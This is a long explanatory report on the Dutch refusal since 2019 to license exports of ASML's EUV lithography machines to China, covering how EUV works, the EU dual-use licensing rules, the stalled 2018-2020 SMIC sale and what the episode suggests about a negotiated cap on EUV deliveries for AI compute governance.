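# The refusal of EUV lithography exports to China since 2019, and what it shows about a cap on EUV deliveries

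## EUV machines, their only maker and what China has been refused

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints circuit patterns on silicon using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). Makers of the most advanced chips use it for the layers with the finest detail. Only ASML, a company in Veldhoven in the Netherlands, sells the machines, and since 2019 the Dutch government has not let any be exported to China.

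The refusal began under pressure from the United States, and the stated reason is national security. It also bears on whether states, including China, could agree to slow the growth of computing power for AI by capping the number of EUV machines that ASML delivers.

### How lithography works

A chip consists of many patterned layers built up on a silicon wafer, a disc 30 centimetres across. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025, describes how a single layer is made. The chipmaker deposits a film of material on the wafer and coats it with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light. The lithography machine then shines light through a mask, a plate carrying the circuit pattern, or reflects light off it, and focuses a shrunken image of the pattern on the wafer. The chipmaker bakes and develops the photoresist to fix the image, etches away the unwanted material with reactive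 gases, strips off the remaining photoresist and begins the next layer. Turning a blank wafer into finished chips can take six months.

The size of the smallest structure that a machine can print, its critical dimension (CD), follows from a formula called the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, describes how well the optics gather and focus that light, and k₁ covers all the gains chipmakers can make by tuning the optics and the process. A shorter wavelength or a larger aperture gives finer detail. ASML's *EUV lithography systems* lists the standard EUV machine with an aperture of 0.33 and a resolution of 13 nm, which implies a k₁ of about 0.32. The newer "High NA" model has an aperture of 0.55 and a resolution of 8 nm.

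The generation before EUV uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, and its best machines work at 193 nm, a wavelength fourteen times as long as EUV's. Immersion DUV machines make up part of the difference by keeping a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture (NA) to about 1.35, far above that of any EUV machine. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *EUV Lithography Science* puts the smallest printable feature at roughly 0.25 × wavelength / NA, which is about 36 nm for an immersion machine.

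Chipmakers got past this limit with multi-patterning, which prints one layer in several exposures or process rounds to get finer lines than one exposure allows. Works in Progress' *The world's most complex machine* (2026), a history of ASML, compares the longer wavelength to a blunt chisel that has to go over the same spot several times. By 2010, multiple exposures at 193 nm could produce a 22 nm feature. But every extra round adds process steps and time, and increases the risk of misalignment between patterns.

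EUV removes many of those rounds. According to Works in Progress, one EUV exposure can replace three or four patterning cycles for "7 nm" chips, and "5 nm" chips might need as many as a hundred steps without EUV. (The industry calls each generation of chips a node, and the number is a label rather than a measurement. The machines that print "3 nm" chips have a resolution of 13 nm.) Fewer rounds also require fewer masks and raise the yield, which is the share of chips on a wafer that work.

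Even the most advanced plants use DUV machines to print the less intricate layers. Chipmakers have also had to bring back double and triple patterning as features shrank further, and ASML markets High NA partly as a way to avoid it. A chipmaker without EUV can still make fairly fine chips, but doing so takes more time and money and wastes more wafers.

### The machine

Researchers in the early years of EUV tried wavelengths from 4 to 40 nm. Hofman (2022) explains in *Making EUV* that they settled on 13.5 nm because it suited light from a tin plasma. A generator shoots droplets of molten tin through a chamber at 70 metres per second. One laser pulse flattens each droplet into a pancake and a stronger one vaporises it, and the resulting plasma gives off EUV light. ASML repeats this 50,000 times a second to get enough light for production.

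Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors, where older machines use lenses. The mirrors are so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its bumps would be millimetres high.

One EUV machine contains 100,000 parts, along with 3,000 cables, 40,000 bolts and two kilometres of hosing, according to *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington. The machine weighs about 180 tonnes and is roughly the size of a school bus. It is shipped in 40 containers, which fill 20 trucks and three cargo planes.

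Prices vary with the model and the year. The machine that a Chinese customer ordered in 2018 cost $150 million, according to the Reuters article *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* (Alper, Sterling and Nellis, 2020). VerWey cites a reported price of $350 million as of 2023. ASML's 2025 results imply an average of about €240 million per machine. EUV system sales were €11.6 billion that year, according to Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q4 2025 earnings summary*, and ASML booked 48 machines, 44 standard and four High NA.

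The number of machines is only a rough measure of how much they can produce. ASML's latest standard model processes 220 wafers an hour, 37% more than the one before it, and the company also upgrades machines already in customers' plants.

### Why only ASML sells them

Japanese and American laboratories did the first work on EUV in the 1980s. In 1997, with public money running out, Intel led a group of American companies into a partnership with three US national laboratories. According to Works in Progress, the partnership put more than $270 million into the technology over six years. At first it admitted only American firms. Its members then let ASML join because they worried about depending on a single small American toolmaker, Silicon Valley Group. In return, ASML had to open a US research centre and buy American components. The partnership kept out Nikon and Canon, ASML's Japanese rivals,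 because many in the United States feared Japanese competition. In 2001 ASML bought Silicon Valley Group, leaving ASML as the only equipment maker in the partnership.

ASML spent more than €6 billion on EUV research over 17 years. In 2012 it sold 23% of itself to its three largest customers, Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, partly to pay for the work. It later bought Cymer, the Californian company developing the light source. Nikon conceded in its annual report for 2013 that its own EUV project had not gone to plan, and never mentioned the project in an annual report again. The first phones with EUV-made chips went on sale in 2019, the year the refusal began.

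ASML is the only company that makes finished EUV machines, but VerWey writes that it reportedly makes only about 15% of the machine in-house and buys the rest from some 5,000 suppliers. The mirrors come from Zeiss and the lasers from Trumpf, both German companies, and parts of the light source come from the United States. A competitor would have to match all of these firms as well as ASML. Because the suppliers are in several countries, governments other than the Dutch could also press their own companies to stop a machine from being built or serviced.

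### What the Netherlands has refused

Dual-use goods are goods with both civilian and military uses. An EUV machine is a fairly clear case, since the chips it helps make can go into phones or weapons. Governments usually require exporters to ask permission to sell such goods abroad, rather than banning the trade outright. Many governments coordinate which goods require permission through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that works by consensus.

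The permission is an export licence, which covers a given export. The government that issues it can attach conditions, set an end date, or revoke it. Each member of the Wassenaar Arrangement decides on its own licences, so a government can block a sale by leaving an application unanswered, without passing a new law or announcing a decision.

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to sell one EUV machine to a customer in China, which press reports identified as Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), the country's leading chipmaker. Alper and colleagues found in the foreign ministry's public database that the licence expired unused on 30 June 2019, and the government did not renew it. In June 2026 ASML responded to a suspicion by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that a machine might be running in China. "ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China,"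 the company told Shah, Dey and Peverieri in *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*. Gore-Langton (2026) noted in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* that nobody had published any evidence for the suspicion.

### A ceiling for one country and a cap for all

The refusal holds deliveries of EUV machines to China at zero. Calling it a "de facto cap" could also suggest that states limit the total number of machines ASML delivers to all customers, which the refusal does not do. TSMC, Samsung and Intel may buy as many as ASML can build.

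Deliveries have grown while the refusal has been in force. ASML booked 44 EUV machines in 2024 and 48 in 2025, and 314 were in operation worldwide by June 2026, according to an internal presentation described in Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*. In October 2026, ASML was under pressure to expand faster than planned as customers repeatedly raised their forecasts. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reported that the company had intended to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028. Together, the two steps would raise capacity by 69%.

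When a manufacturer has more orders than it can fill, a machine withheld from one buyer probably goes to another. In that case, refusing exports to China changes where EUV machines are installed but has little effect on how many there are. ASML has said that export curbs would have little effect on its results because demand elsewhere makes up for lost Chinese sales. Under a cap on all deliveries, ASML could not make up for lost sales by delivering more machines to other buyers.

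A negotiated cap would also differ politically from the refusal. China never agreed to the refusal and suffers most of the harm from it, while the United States, which asked for it, gives up no machines of its own. Under a negotiated cap, every state with an advanced chip industry would have to accept fewer machines than its companies want to buy, and each would want proof that the others were staying within their limits.

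Arms control has long distinguished non-proliferation from arms limitation. Non-proliferation keeps a technology from those who lack it but lets those who have it build more. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Belfield, who described the US restrictions of 2022 and 2023 on AI chip exports as "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime". The term also fits the refusal to export EUV machines to China. A cap on all EUV deliveries would be closer to an arms limitation treaty.

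### Why AI governance takes an interest

VerWey wrote in 2024 that all of the most advanced AI chips come from production lines that use EUV machines. TSMC uses these machines to make Nvidia's chips. Training and running large AI models takes great numbers of these chips. Anyone who wants to limit computing power can try to count the chips, which number in the millions, or look further up the supply chain to the EUV machines, which number in the hundreds and are all sold by one company.

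Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, follow that reasoning. The three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that regards advanced AI as a possible cause of human extinction. They list restricting access to EUV machines among the ways to keep "certain actors" from building dangerous systems, as the Netherlands has restricted China's access. They also sketch a worldwide moratorium on producing new AI chips, which would bind all states equally. They think controls on equipment and materials would still take significant effort to implement, but they see no technical obstacle to shutting down a chip plant in a way that others can verify.

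The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is more permissive and would let chip production continue under monitoring, with EUV machines among the monitored inputs. Its notes treat a ban on all new AI chips as a fallback if monitoring proves infeasible. They also raise the possibility that a country might join, build up a chip industry, and then withdraw with its plants intact. That is a good reason to count machines as well as chips, since a plant goes on producing for years.

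A cap on EUV deliveries has two drawbacks. First, it slows growth but leaves the machines already at customers' plants running, and lithography machines last a long time. About 95% of the systems ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. Second, it would affect makers of phone processors and ordinary memory chips as well as makers of AI chips, because they buy EUV machines too.

Perhaps for these reasons, a numerical cap on EUV deliveries is not a standard item in treaty proposals. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, sorted the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements. Only two included export controls on chipmaking equipment, and the same two included caps on chip production. Their tables have no category for a limit on the number of machines delivered. They consider a complete halt to chip production feasible because there are so few advanced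 chip plants, makers of high-bandwidth memory and suppliers of EUV machines. But they assess only technical feasibility and set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions. The Dutch refusal offers more evidence about those frictions, with more than seven years of licensing decisions and diplomatic pressure behind it.

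## How an EUV machine comes to need a Dutch export licence

ASML needs a licence to export an EUV machine from the EU to China, although no law forbids it to sell one to a Chinese chipmaker. It applies to Dutch customs, and the Dutch government decides whether to grant the licence. EUV machines are on the Wassenaar Arrangement's list of dual-use goods, and an EU regulation makes the licence requirement legally binding.

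### From the Wassenaar list to EU law

The Wassenaar list does not bind companies, so each government has to write it into its own law. EU members do this together through Annex I of the EU Dual-Use Regulation, which lists the goods that need permission to leave the EU.

Lithography equipment is item 3.B.1.f on the Wassenaar list and 3B001.f in Annex I. The 3 stands for electronics and the B for test, inspection and production equipment. In the EU's numbering, a 0 after the letter means the control comes from Wassenaar.

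The EU usually amends the list at least once a year, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *The EU Commission's delegated Regulation updating Annex I* (2025). The European Commission adopts a new version, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments have two months to object. The text then applies directly in every member state. The whole process can take most of a year. For example, the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) cites a Wassenaar list of 5 December 2024 as one source for amendments that took effect on 15 November 2025.

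### The two tests for a lithography machine

The wording in force in 2022 is in the European Commission's *Corrigendum to Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/1* (2022). It concerns machines that align a wafer and expose it one section at a time, using light or X-rays. Such a machine needs a licence if it meets either of two conditions:

- its light source has a wavelength shorter than 193 nm; or
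- it can produce a pattern with a minimum resolvable feature size (MRF) of 45 nm or less.

The MRF is a calculated figure, and the regulation gives the formula:

MRF = wavelength × K / numerical aperture

The wavelength (in nanometres) and the numerical aperture are the same as in the Rayleigh criterion. The regulation replaces the criterion's k₁, which falls as a chipmaker improves its process, with a constant K of 0.35, so a machine's MRF does not depend on who buys it.

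| Machine | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | MRF with K = 0.35 | Needs a licence under 3B001.f? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 14.3 nm | Yes |
| High NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 8.6 nm | Yes |
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 50.0 nm | No |

An EUV machine needs a licence solely because of the wavelength of its light. Its minimum resolvable feature size (MRF) is also far below 45 nm, but nobody has to calculate it. The machine's speed and accuracy do not matter either, so ASML could not avoid the requirement by designing a slower or less accurate EUV model for China.

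Neither condition covered immersion DUV machines. Their light has a wavelength of 193 nm, and the first condition covers only shorter wavelengths. Their MRF of about 50 nm is just above the 45 nm limit. To reach 45 nm with the same light, a machine would need a numerical aperture of 1.50, but ASML's immersion machines have 1.35. The MRF condition therefore covered no ASML machines beyond those the wavelength condition already covered.

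That outcome depended on the choice of K. The practical limit of about 36 nm for a single immersion exposure corresponds to a K of 0.25. Any K below about 0.31 would have brought immersion machines under the limit, as the Dutch national list of 2023 did by using 0.25. The formula also ignores multi-patterning.

An exporter could not avoid the rule by sending an EUV machine in pieces, because entry 3B001 also covers "specially designed components and accessories" (European Commission, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003*, 2025). Nearby entries cover blank plates for EUV masks, photoresists for wavelengths below 15 nm, software for designing EUV mask patterns, and the know-how for developing or producing the machines. The minimum know-how that a buyer needs to install, run and repair a machine is exempt if the government has already approved that machine's export.

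### Whether later updates changed the rule

The 2025 regulation replaced the whole of Annex I but kept both conditions in 3B001.f, with K still at 0.35. It also added a second lithography entry, 3B501.f, aimed at the better immersion DUV machines, with K at 0.25.

The new entry repeated the condition about wavelengths shorter than 193 nm, so EUV machines were briefly on the list twice. The repetition was probably left over from drafting, since *Technical Proposals*, a set of draft controls on a Latvian government website, presents the same text as a new version of Wassenaar's 3.B.1.f, where the wavelength condition belonged. On 9 February 2026 the European Commission replaced the repeated line with "not used" in a correction, published in Spanish as *Corrección de errores del Reglamento Delegado (UE) 2025/2003 de la Comisión* (2026). EUV machines were then listed only under 3B001.f.

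The latest version of Annex I took effect on 20 November 2026. AEB's *Check your material master* (2026), a guide from an export control software vendor, lists several additions under 3B501, some for EUV lithography and EUV masks. It mentions no change to 3B001.f, so the conditions for EUV machines are probably the same as in 2022.

### A licence requirement rather than a ban

Goods in Annex I always need a licence to leave the EU, according to AEB. Some shipments don't need a separate application, because the EU has issued general authorisations for certain goods and destinations. For other exports, the exporter must apply to the government, which may grant or refuse the licence.

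The Wassenaar Arrangement does not forbid the sale of EUV machines to China, although press reports sometimes state that it does. Its lithography entry describes machines and names no countries. The 2018 licence confirms this, since the Dutch government could grant it while the machine was under export control, and could later let it lapse without any change to the list.

The refusal would therefore be easy to reverse in law, although there are political obstacles. A Dutch minister could approve a sale to China without the agreement of Wassenaar's other members or the European Commission.

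### How the Dutch government assesses an application

The exporter applies to Dutch customs, and the minister for foreign trade is responsible for the final decision, according to Baker McKenzie (2023). The firm was describing the procedure for the 2023 national list, but customs also handles licences for goods in Annex I. When part of the national list moved into Annex I in November 2025, customs replaced the existing licences with new ones under the EU regulation, taking account of the old licences' remaining term and value (*Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025*, 2025). By then a state secretary, a junior minister, held the trade portfolio.

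In a letter to parliament on 8 March 2023, trade minister Liesje Schreinemacher explained how the government judges licence applications. The letter was published in *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023), a series of Dutch government papers on arms exports. The government considers each case separately. It aims to prevent Dutch goods from contributing to undesired end uses, such as military use or weapons of mass destruction, to avoid unwanted long-term strategic dependence, and to maintain the Netherlands' technological leadership. Officials estimate the risk to one or more of these aims from the product's properties, its possible uses, its end user and its destination country.

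The policy is officially neutral between countries. Schreinemacher's letter does not mention China, and the licence requirement also applies to American and Taiwanese buyers. But the government considers the destination in each licence decision, so it can refuse a sale to one country and approve the sale of the same machine to another.

The three aims give the government wide discretion. Only the first depends mainly on what the buyer does with the machine. Even if a Chinese chipmaker convinced Dutch officials that it would make only phone processors, they could still refuse because the sale would weaken the Dutch technological lead. In negotiations over a cap, China could therefore offer inspections and promises about use without removing the government's other reasons to refuse. Schreinemacher gave no weights or thresholds for the three aims, so an outsider cannot use them to predict how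 the government will decide a given case.

The aims are also more recent than the refusal. Schreinemacher traced them to a framework the government described to parliament in December 2022, more than three years after the licence for the Chinese sale lapsed. The government now uses them to justify its decisions, but they are weak evidence of why it acted as it did in 2019.

### Why the Wassenaar list is hard to change

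Wassenaar decides by consensus, so any member can block a change. In her letter, Schreinemacher wrote that the Netherlands would propose its new controls on chipmaking equipment to Wassenaar, because such measures work best when many countries adopt them. She thought agreement was unlikely and pointed out that Russia, a member, could block the proposal. Members keep proposals and discussions confidential, so outsiders struggle to find out which proposals failed and who opposed them.

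Two years later the European Commission (2025) said Russia's behaviour since its attack on Ukraine had made it difficult to reach agreement in the export control groups. Wassenaar still works to some extent. Its members issued a revised list in December 2024, and The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reported that the EU's latest update reflects further decisions from 2025.

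EU governments have found a way around the consensus rule. Article 17(1) of the Dual-Use Regulation, quoted in Mondaq's *EU updates dual use export control list*, allows the Commission to amend Annex I in line with commitments that member states have accepted as members of groups such as Wassenaar. On 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission used these commitments as a basis for new entries. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* (2025) describes them as addressing risks on which the international groups could not agree unanimously but EU members could. The 5 in 3B501 distinguishes such an entry from one that Wassenaar has adopted.

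This workaround gives the EU a common list but does not commit Wassenaar's other members. Japan, which also makes lithography machines, would have to decide separately whether to adopt a control that only the EU had agreed on. The entry for EUV machines has wider support because it is on the Wassenaar list itself.

Removing EUV machines from the list would also require consensus, so Russia cannot remove them alone. China is not a member of Wassenaar and has no vote. If states wanted China to accept a cap on EUV deliveries, they would have to negotiate it somewhere else or admit China to the group.

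### What counts as an export

The Dual-Use Regulation treats a shipment as an export when it leaves the EU, so ASML does not need an export licence for every machine that leaves its factory. A delivery from Veldhoven to a chip plant in Germany or Ireland is a transfer within the EU, and most dual-use goods need no licence for such transfers.

The exceptions are in Annex IV, a shorter list of especially sensitive goods that need a licence even when they move between member states. The version in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/1749* (2020) included certain noise reduction systems for ships of 1,000 tonnes or more. Lithography machines are not on Annex IV, so ASML can deliver an EUV machine to a plant elsewhere in the EU without that licence. According to Baker McKenzie, the Dutch national list of 2023 also exempts transfers within the EU from its licence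 requirement.

An owner in Ireland would also need a licence to send a machine to China, because Annex I applies in all member states and covers used goods as well as new ones. But the Irish authorities would decide on that application, not the Dutch government. Refusing the licence is a Dutch practice rather than an EU rule, and it has been enough so far because ASML makes the machines in the Netherlands. Once a machine is in Taiwan or South Korea, its resale depends mainly on local law and on any conditions the Dutch government attached to the original licence.

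Dutch export licences carry a term and a value, so the government could use them to limit how many machines ASML sends outside the EU. The licences would not cover machines delivered to plants inside the EU, including the Netherlands, because those deliveries are not legally exports. A cap on all deliveries would therefore need a separate rule on what ASML may produce or sell.

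## How the sale to a Chinese chipmaker was stopped, 2018 to 2020

The Dutch government approved the sale of an EUV machine to a Chinese chipmaker in 2018 and stopped it a year later without publicly refusing it. The licence expired, ASML applied for a new one, and the government did not decide on the application. Most of what outsiders know about the reasons comes from a Reuters investigation of January 2020, for which Alper and colleagues spoke to anonymous sources familiar with an American campaign against the sale. The US ambassador to the Netherlands confirmed the pressure on the record later that month.

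### The order and the first licence

SMIC ordered the machine in April 2018, according to Nikkei Asian Review (2019), which first reported the delay. Shortly before, the United States had banned ZTE, China's second-largest maker of telecoms equipment, from using American technology. The machine and its service contracts cost about €150 million, more than SMIC's profit for 2018 ($134 million).

SMIC could not yet have used the machine for production. Bits&Chips, a Dutch trade publication, commented then that the company had no need for EUV in manufacturing, and that Intel, TSMC and Samsung had also had machines to experiment with for years beforehand. One machine would have added little to China's chip output, but it would have let SMIC's engineers start learning to use EUV early.

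The Dutch government granted the licence in 2018. One of Nikkei Asian Review's sources said ASML planned to deliver the machine at the end of 2019 and finish installing it by mid-2020. But the licence expired on 30 June 2019, about six months before the planned delivery, so the government could stop the sale by not renewing the licence, without having to revoke it. Unless the delivery date had slipped, ASML's original plan already required a renewal.

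### The American campaign

Alper and colleagues report that the campaign began in 2018, after the Dutch had granted the licence. De Chant (2021), in *The Chip Choke Point*, cites a former senior US official who said the lobbying started almost as soon as SMIC placed its order. American and Dutch officials held at least four rounds of talks over the following months. US defence department officials met their Dutch counterparts several times to discuss the security risks, and meetings took place at the Dutch embassy in Washington in late 2018 and January 2019.

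De Chant reports that the Americans also sought assurances from Japan that it would not sell next-generation lithography machines to SMIC or any other Chinese company. Japan had no EUV machine to sell, so it would have lost little by promising this. Such a promise may have helped persuade the Dutch, who would otherwise have worried that a Japanese competitor might eventually take the business they gave up.

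Mike Pompeo, the US secretary of state, visited the Netherlands in June 2019 and urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to block the sale, three sources told Alper and colleagues. Publicly, Pompeo told reporters in The Hague on 3 June that allies should not do "anything that would endanger our shared security interest", but did not mention chip equipment.

The licence expired at the end of that month. On 18 July Rutte visited the White House, where Charles Kupperman, the deputy national security adviser, raised the sale with the Dutch delegation. The Americans gave Rutte a classified intelligence report on what might happen if China acquired ASML's technology. Alper and colleagues could not determine whether President Donald Trump discussed the sale with Rutte. Shortly after the visit, they write, the Dutch government decided not to renew the licence.

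Dutch authorities normally take eight weeks to approve or reject an application. Counted from the day the old licence expired, that period ended on 25 August, and the foreign ministry's public database showed no new licence by then. Rutte's visit came 18 days after the expiry, when his government would normally have been considering the new licence.

*Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*, from IEP@BU, a policy institute at Bocconi University in Milan, says the Americans won Rutte over before 30 June. The earlier lobbying may well have made Dutch officials hesitate. But the old licence would have expired that day whatever Rutte thought, so its expiry is not evidence that he had already made up his mind.

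Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Government Pressured Dutch Officials Against Giving Chinese Access to 7nm EUV* and Silicon UK's *US 'Pressured' Netherlands To Block China Chip Equipment Sale* date the White House visit to July 2018, a year too early. Alper and colleagues place it six weeks after Pompeo's trip to The Hague, which was in June 2019. If Rutte had received the intelligence report in July 2018, his government would have left the licence in force for almost a year after the warning.

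### Why Washington had to persuade

The United States could not simply forbid the sale. Its de minimis rule requires a US licence for a foreign-made product if US-made content exceeds a set share of its value, and the threshold for the EUV machine was 25%. In written answers to parliament, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2020), the Dutch trade minister, Sigrid Kaag, explained that only American parts that are themselves under US export control count towards that threshold.

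Two sources told Alper and colleagues that the US Department of Commerce had audited the EUV machine. One of them said the machine fell short of the threshold, so no US licence was needed.

This important finding rests on a single anonymous source, but other evidence supports it. One of Nikkei Asian Review's sources said that ASML makes about a fifth of its components at its plant in Connecticut. That figure may be a share of parts rather than of value, and it leaves out American suppliers elsewhere, so the true share could have been close to the limit. The trade site optics.org reported in *ASML looks to future as focus falls on China-US tension* (2020) that the vast majority of the parts came from Europe. The American campaign also supports the finding, since the United States would have had little reason to lobby the Dutch for months if it could have required a licence itself.

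According to the think tank CEPA, US officials pointed out to the Dutch that ASML's machines depended on American components, and that Washington had "the authority to restrict exports of those parts to ...". Carrying out that threat could have hurt Intel, Samsung and TSMC, which were waiting for machines built with the same parts. Still, the Dutch had to weigh it alongside the American arguments about security.

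The Dutch government had the legal power to allow or stop the sale, and no US rule of 2019 prohibited it, but later reports often describe the episode as an American ban. Fortune (2024) attributed the end of EUV sales to China to US rules imposed in 2019, and The Economist wrote in 2026 that America had blocked the exports since 2019. The Economist's wording is fair as a description of American influence.

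James Andrew Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told De Chant that the Dutch would have approved the licence if left alone. Noah Barkin of the research firm Rhodium Group told De Chant that Europeans at the time worried mostly about Chinese companies buying European ones, and that the Trump administration's much broader approach to export controls took the Dutch government by surprise.

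The Dutch had already licensed the sale once, in 2018, which supports Lewis's account. But Dutch officials never confirmed that American pressure changed their minds. Rutte's office told Alper and colleagues that the government could not discuss individual licences, and the foreign ministry said only that such decisions were at its sovereign discretion.

### Refusing by not deciding

ASML applied for a new licence in June 2019, according to WorldECR's *US puts pressure on Netherlands to block 'sensitive technology' exports to China* (2020). In November 2019 ASML told Nikkei Asian Review that the Dutch government was still processing its request. SMIC said the project was at the "paperwork stage".

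Leaving the application open spared the government from having to justify a refusal. *Het Nederlandse wapenexportbeleid in 2019* (Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken, 2020) explains that in 2019 the government judged applications for dual-use goods mainly by the risk of undesired end use. Officials had accepted that risk for the same sale a year earlier, so to reject the new application they would have had to explain what had changed. An American intelligence report might have supplied a reason, but they could hardly have quoted from it, and it would have been awkward to tell China that they were refusing at an ally's request.

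ASML could also have contested a rejection in court. Dutch administrative law lets an applicant go to court over a late decision too, but the court usually just orders the government to decide, which might only have produced a rejection. There is no public sign that ASML tried this. One source familiar with the company's thinking told Nikkei Asian Review that ASML was holding back the machine to avoid upsetting the US government, but did not want its Chinese customers to feel bad about the delay. A pending application suited ASML fairly well, since the company could tell SMIC that the sale was still possible.

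The government probably gained less from avoiding publication. The foreign ministry's annual report for 2019 lists rejected applications individually for military goods but gives mainly statistics for dual-use goods, so a formal rejection might never have appeared there under ASML's name. But ASML would have had to tell its customer, and the news would probably have leaked, as news of the delay did.

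The government could also still approve the sale later. If relations between the United States and China had improved, a minister could have signed the licence without withdrawing a refusal. Nikkei Asian Review interpreted ASML's use of the word "delay" to mean that a shipment was still possible.

ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, said in January 2020 that he was surprised at how long the export licence renewal was taking. SMIC had planned on delivery within the year and did not know whether to keep waiting. By March 2020 it was publicly promising to match TSMC's previous generation of chips without EUV by the end of the year.

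Other Chinese chipmakers knew even less. They could not tell whether the Dutch government objected to SMIC in particular or to any Chinese buyer, and it had set no conditions they could try to meet. A negotiated cap could not be this unclear, because states would need to know in advance how many machines their companies may receive.

### The reactions in January 2020

After Reuters published its investigation, the Chinese and American ambassadors to the Netherlands, Xu Hong and Pete Hoekstra, spoke to the Dutch business newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*. Xu said the Netherlands was politicising its trade with China under American pressure, and warned that relations would suffer if this continued. Hoekstra did not deny the pressure, and said his government had made it very clear to the Dutch that this was "extremely sensitive technology which does not belong in certain places", according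 to DutchNews.nl's *US ambassador confirms pressure to refuse ASML export licence for China* (2020).

Hoekstra's statement is the best confirmation of the campaign, because he was speaking openly for the government that ran it. It does not confirm the details, such as the intelligence report or the audit.

Knoop reported in *Het Financieele Dagblad* that almost every party in parliament agreed the Netherlands should decide for itself who gets an export licence. Arne Weverling, of Rutte's own party, said the minister did not need ambassadors to make that decision. Kees Verhoeven, from another governing party, compared the country to a ping-pong ball between China and the United States and wanted the cabinet to agree on a common position with Germany and France. Knoop doubted that these firm words would lead to much, because Dutch politicians had spoken just as firmly about the Chinese telecoms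 company Huawei and had then struggled to act.

Wennink said the delay would have "zero impact" on ASML's finances. The company had sold 26 EUV machines in 2019 and expected to ship 35 in 2020, so losing one order made little difference. DutchNews.nl reported that ASML was also counting on billions of euros from future EUV sales in China. Those sales were a larger loss than the single order, but they were years away.

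China's warning had no visible effect on ASML's other business there. China's share of the company's revenue rose from 12% in 2019 to 18% in 2020, according to De Chant. Between March 2020 and March 2021, SMIC ordered $1.2 billion of DUV machines (ASML 2021), enough to buy eight EUV machines at the 2018 price. It was a risky time to stock up, because the US government put SMIC on a trade blacklist in December 2020, and American companies then needed special approval to supply it.

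### What parliament learned

In September 2020 the parliamentary committee for foreign trade asked Kaag to report in writing on ASML's licence. Her reply of 27 October had only two substantive sentences. Kaag (2020) wrote that the cabinet never gives information about pending applications, but that she would make a single exception for this one because of its special importance and provide information in a confidential annex. Only members of parliament could read the annex, at parliament's information office.

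Even so, Kaag's public letter referred to a pending application, which confirmed that the government had still not decided almost 16 months after the licence expired. That was more than eight times the normal period.

The annex let parliament check on the minister without the government taking a public position. But members who had read it could not use its contents in open debate. Voters, ASML's competitors and the Chinese government had to rely on press reports based on anonymous sources.

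### Whether the government ever decided

ASML told De Chant in February 2021 that the Dutch government was still processing its request. Neither the government nor ASML appears to have announced a decision or a withdrawal since then.

Public records cannot settle the matter. The foreign ministry told Nieuwsuur (2025), a Dutch television news programme, that its public lists contain all the licences it has issued. The lists would therefore omit any application that the ministry has rejected, that ASML has withdrawn or that is still open. In July 2026 the trade minister, Sjoerdsma (2026), repeated in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* that the cabinet does not discuss individual companies in public. He was answering questions about the American suspicion that an EUV machine had reached China, but he still did not disclose the licensing history.

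The application could therefore still be formally pending after more than seven years, though ASML or the ministry more likely closed it quietly at some point. Either way, ASML did not get a licence, and a formal rejection would not have changed what it could ship.

### What the Biden administration asked for

Joe Biden's administration continued its predecessor's request. Less than a month after Biden took office in January 2021, his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called his Dutch counterpart to discuss cooperation on advanced technology. The administration asked the Dutch to restrict exports of EUV machines to China on national security grounds, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Biden Also Slows China's Semiconductor Rise*, which summarised a Wall Street Journal report. Clark (2021) wrote in the New York Times article *The Tech Cold War's 'Most Complicated Machine' That's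 Out of China's Reach* that by July the machine had become a key lever for policymakers in Washington.

The Dutch could agree by continuing to leave the application undecided, as they had for a year and a half.

Fortune (2021) reported that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an official advisory body, had advised the US government to work directly with the Netherlands and Japan to deny China licences for immersion DUV machines as well as EUV machines. The commission considered the Wassenaar Arrangement too slow and noted that decisions made under it were not binding. It expected that denying the licences would slow China's efforts to mass-produce "7 nm" and "5 nm" chips, and would make it harder for Chinese companies to repair or replace the equipment they already had.

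### What became of SMIC's machine

Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that the only EUV machine SMIC had ever bought was still in the Netherlands, but gave no source. If the machine was finished, it seems unlikely that it has sat in a warehouse since about 2019, because ASML had orders for at least 42 more EUV machines in early 2021, and Wennink had said that ASML would send machines elsewhere if it could not ship them to China. ASML probably either sold SMIC's machine to another customer or never finished building it. ASML has not said publicly which happened, or whether SMIC got back any money it had paid.

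## How the controls were extended to DUV machines, parts and service, 2022 to 2025

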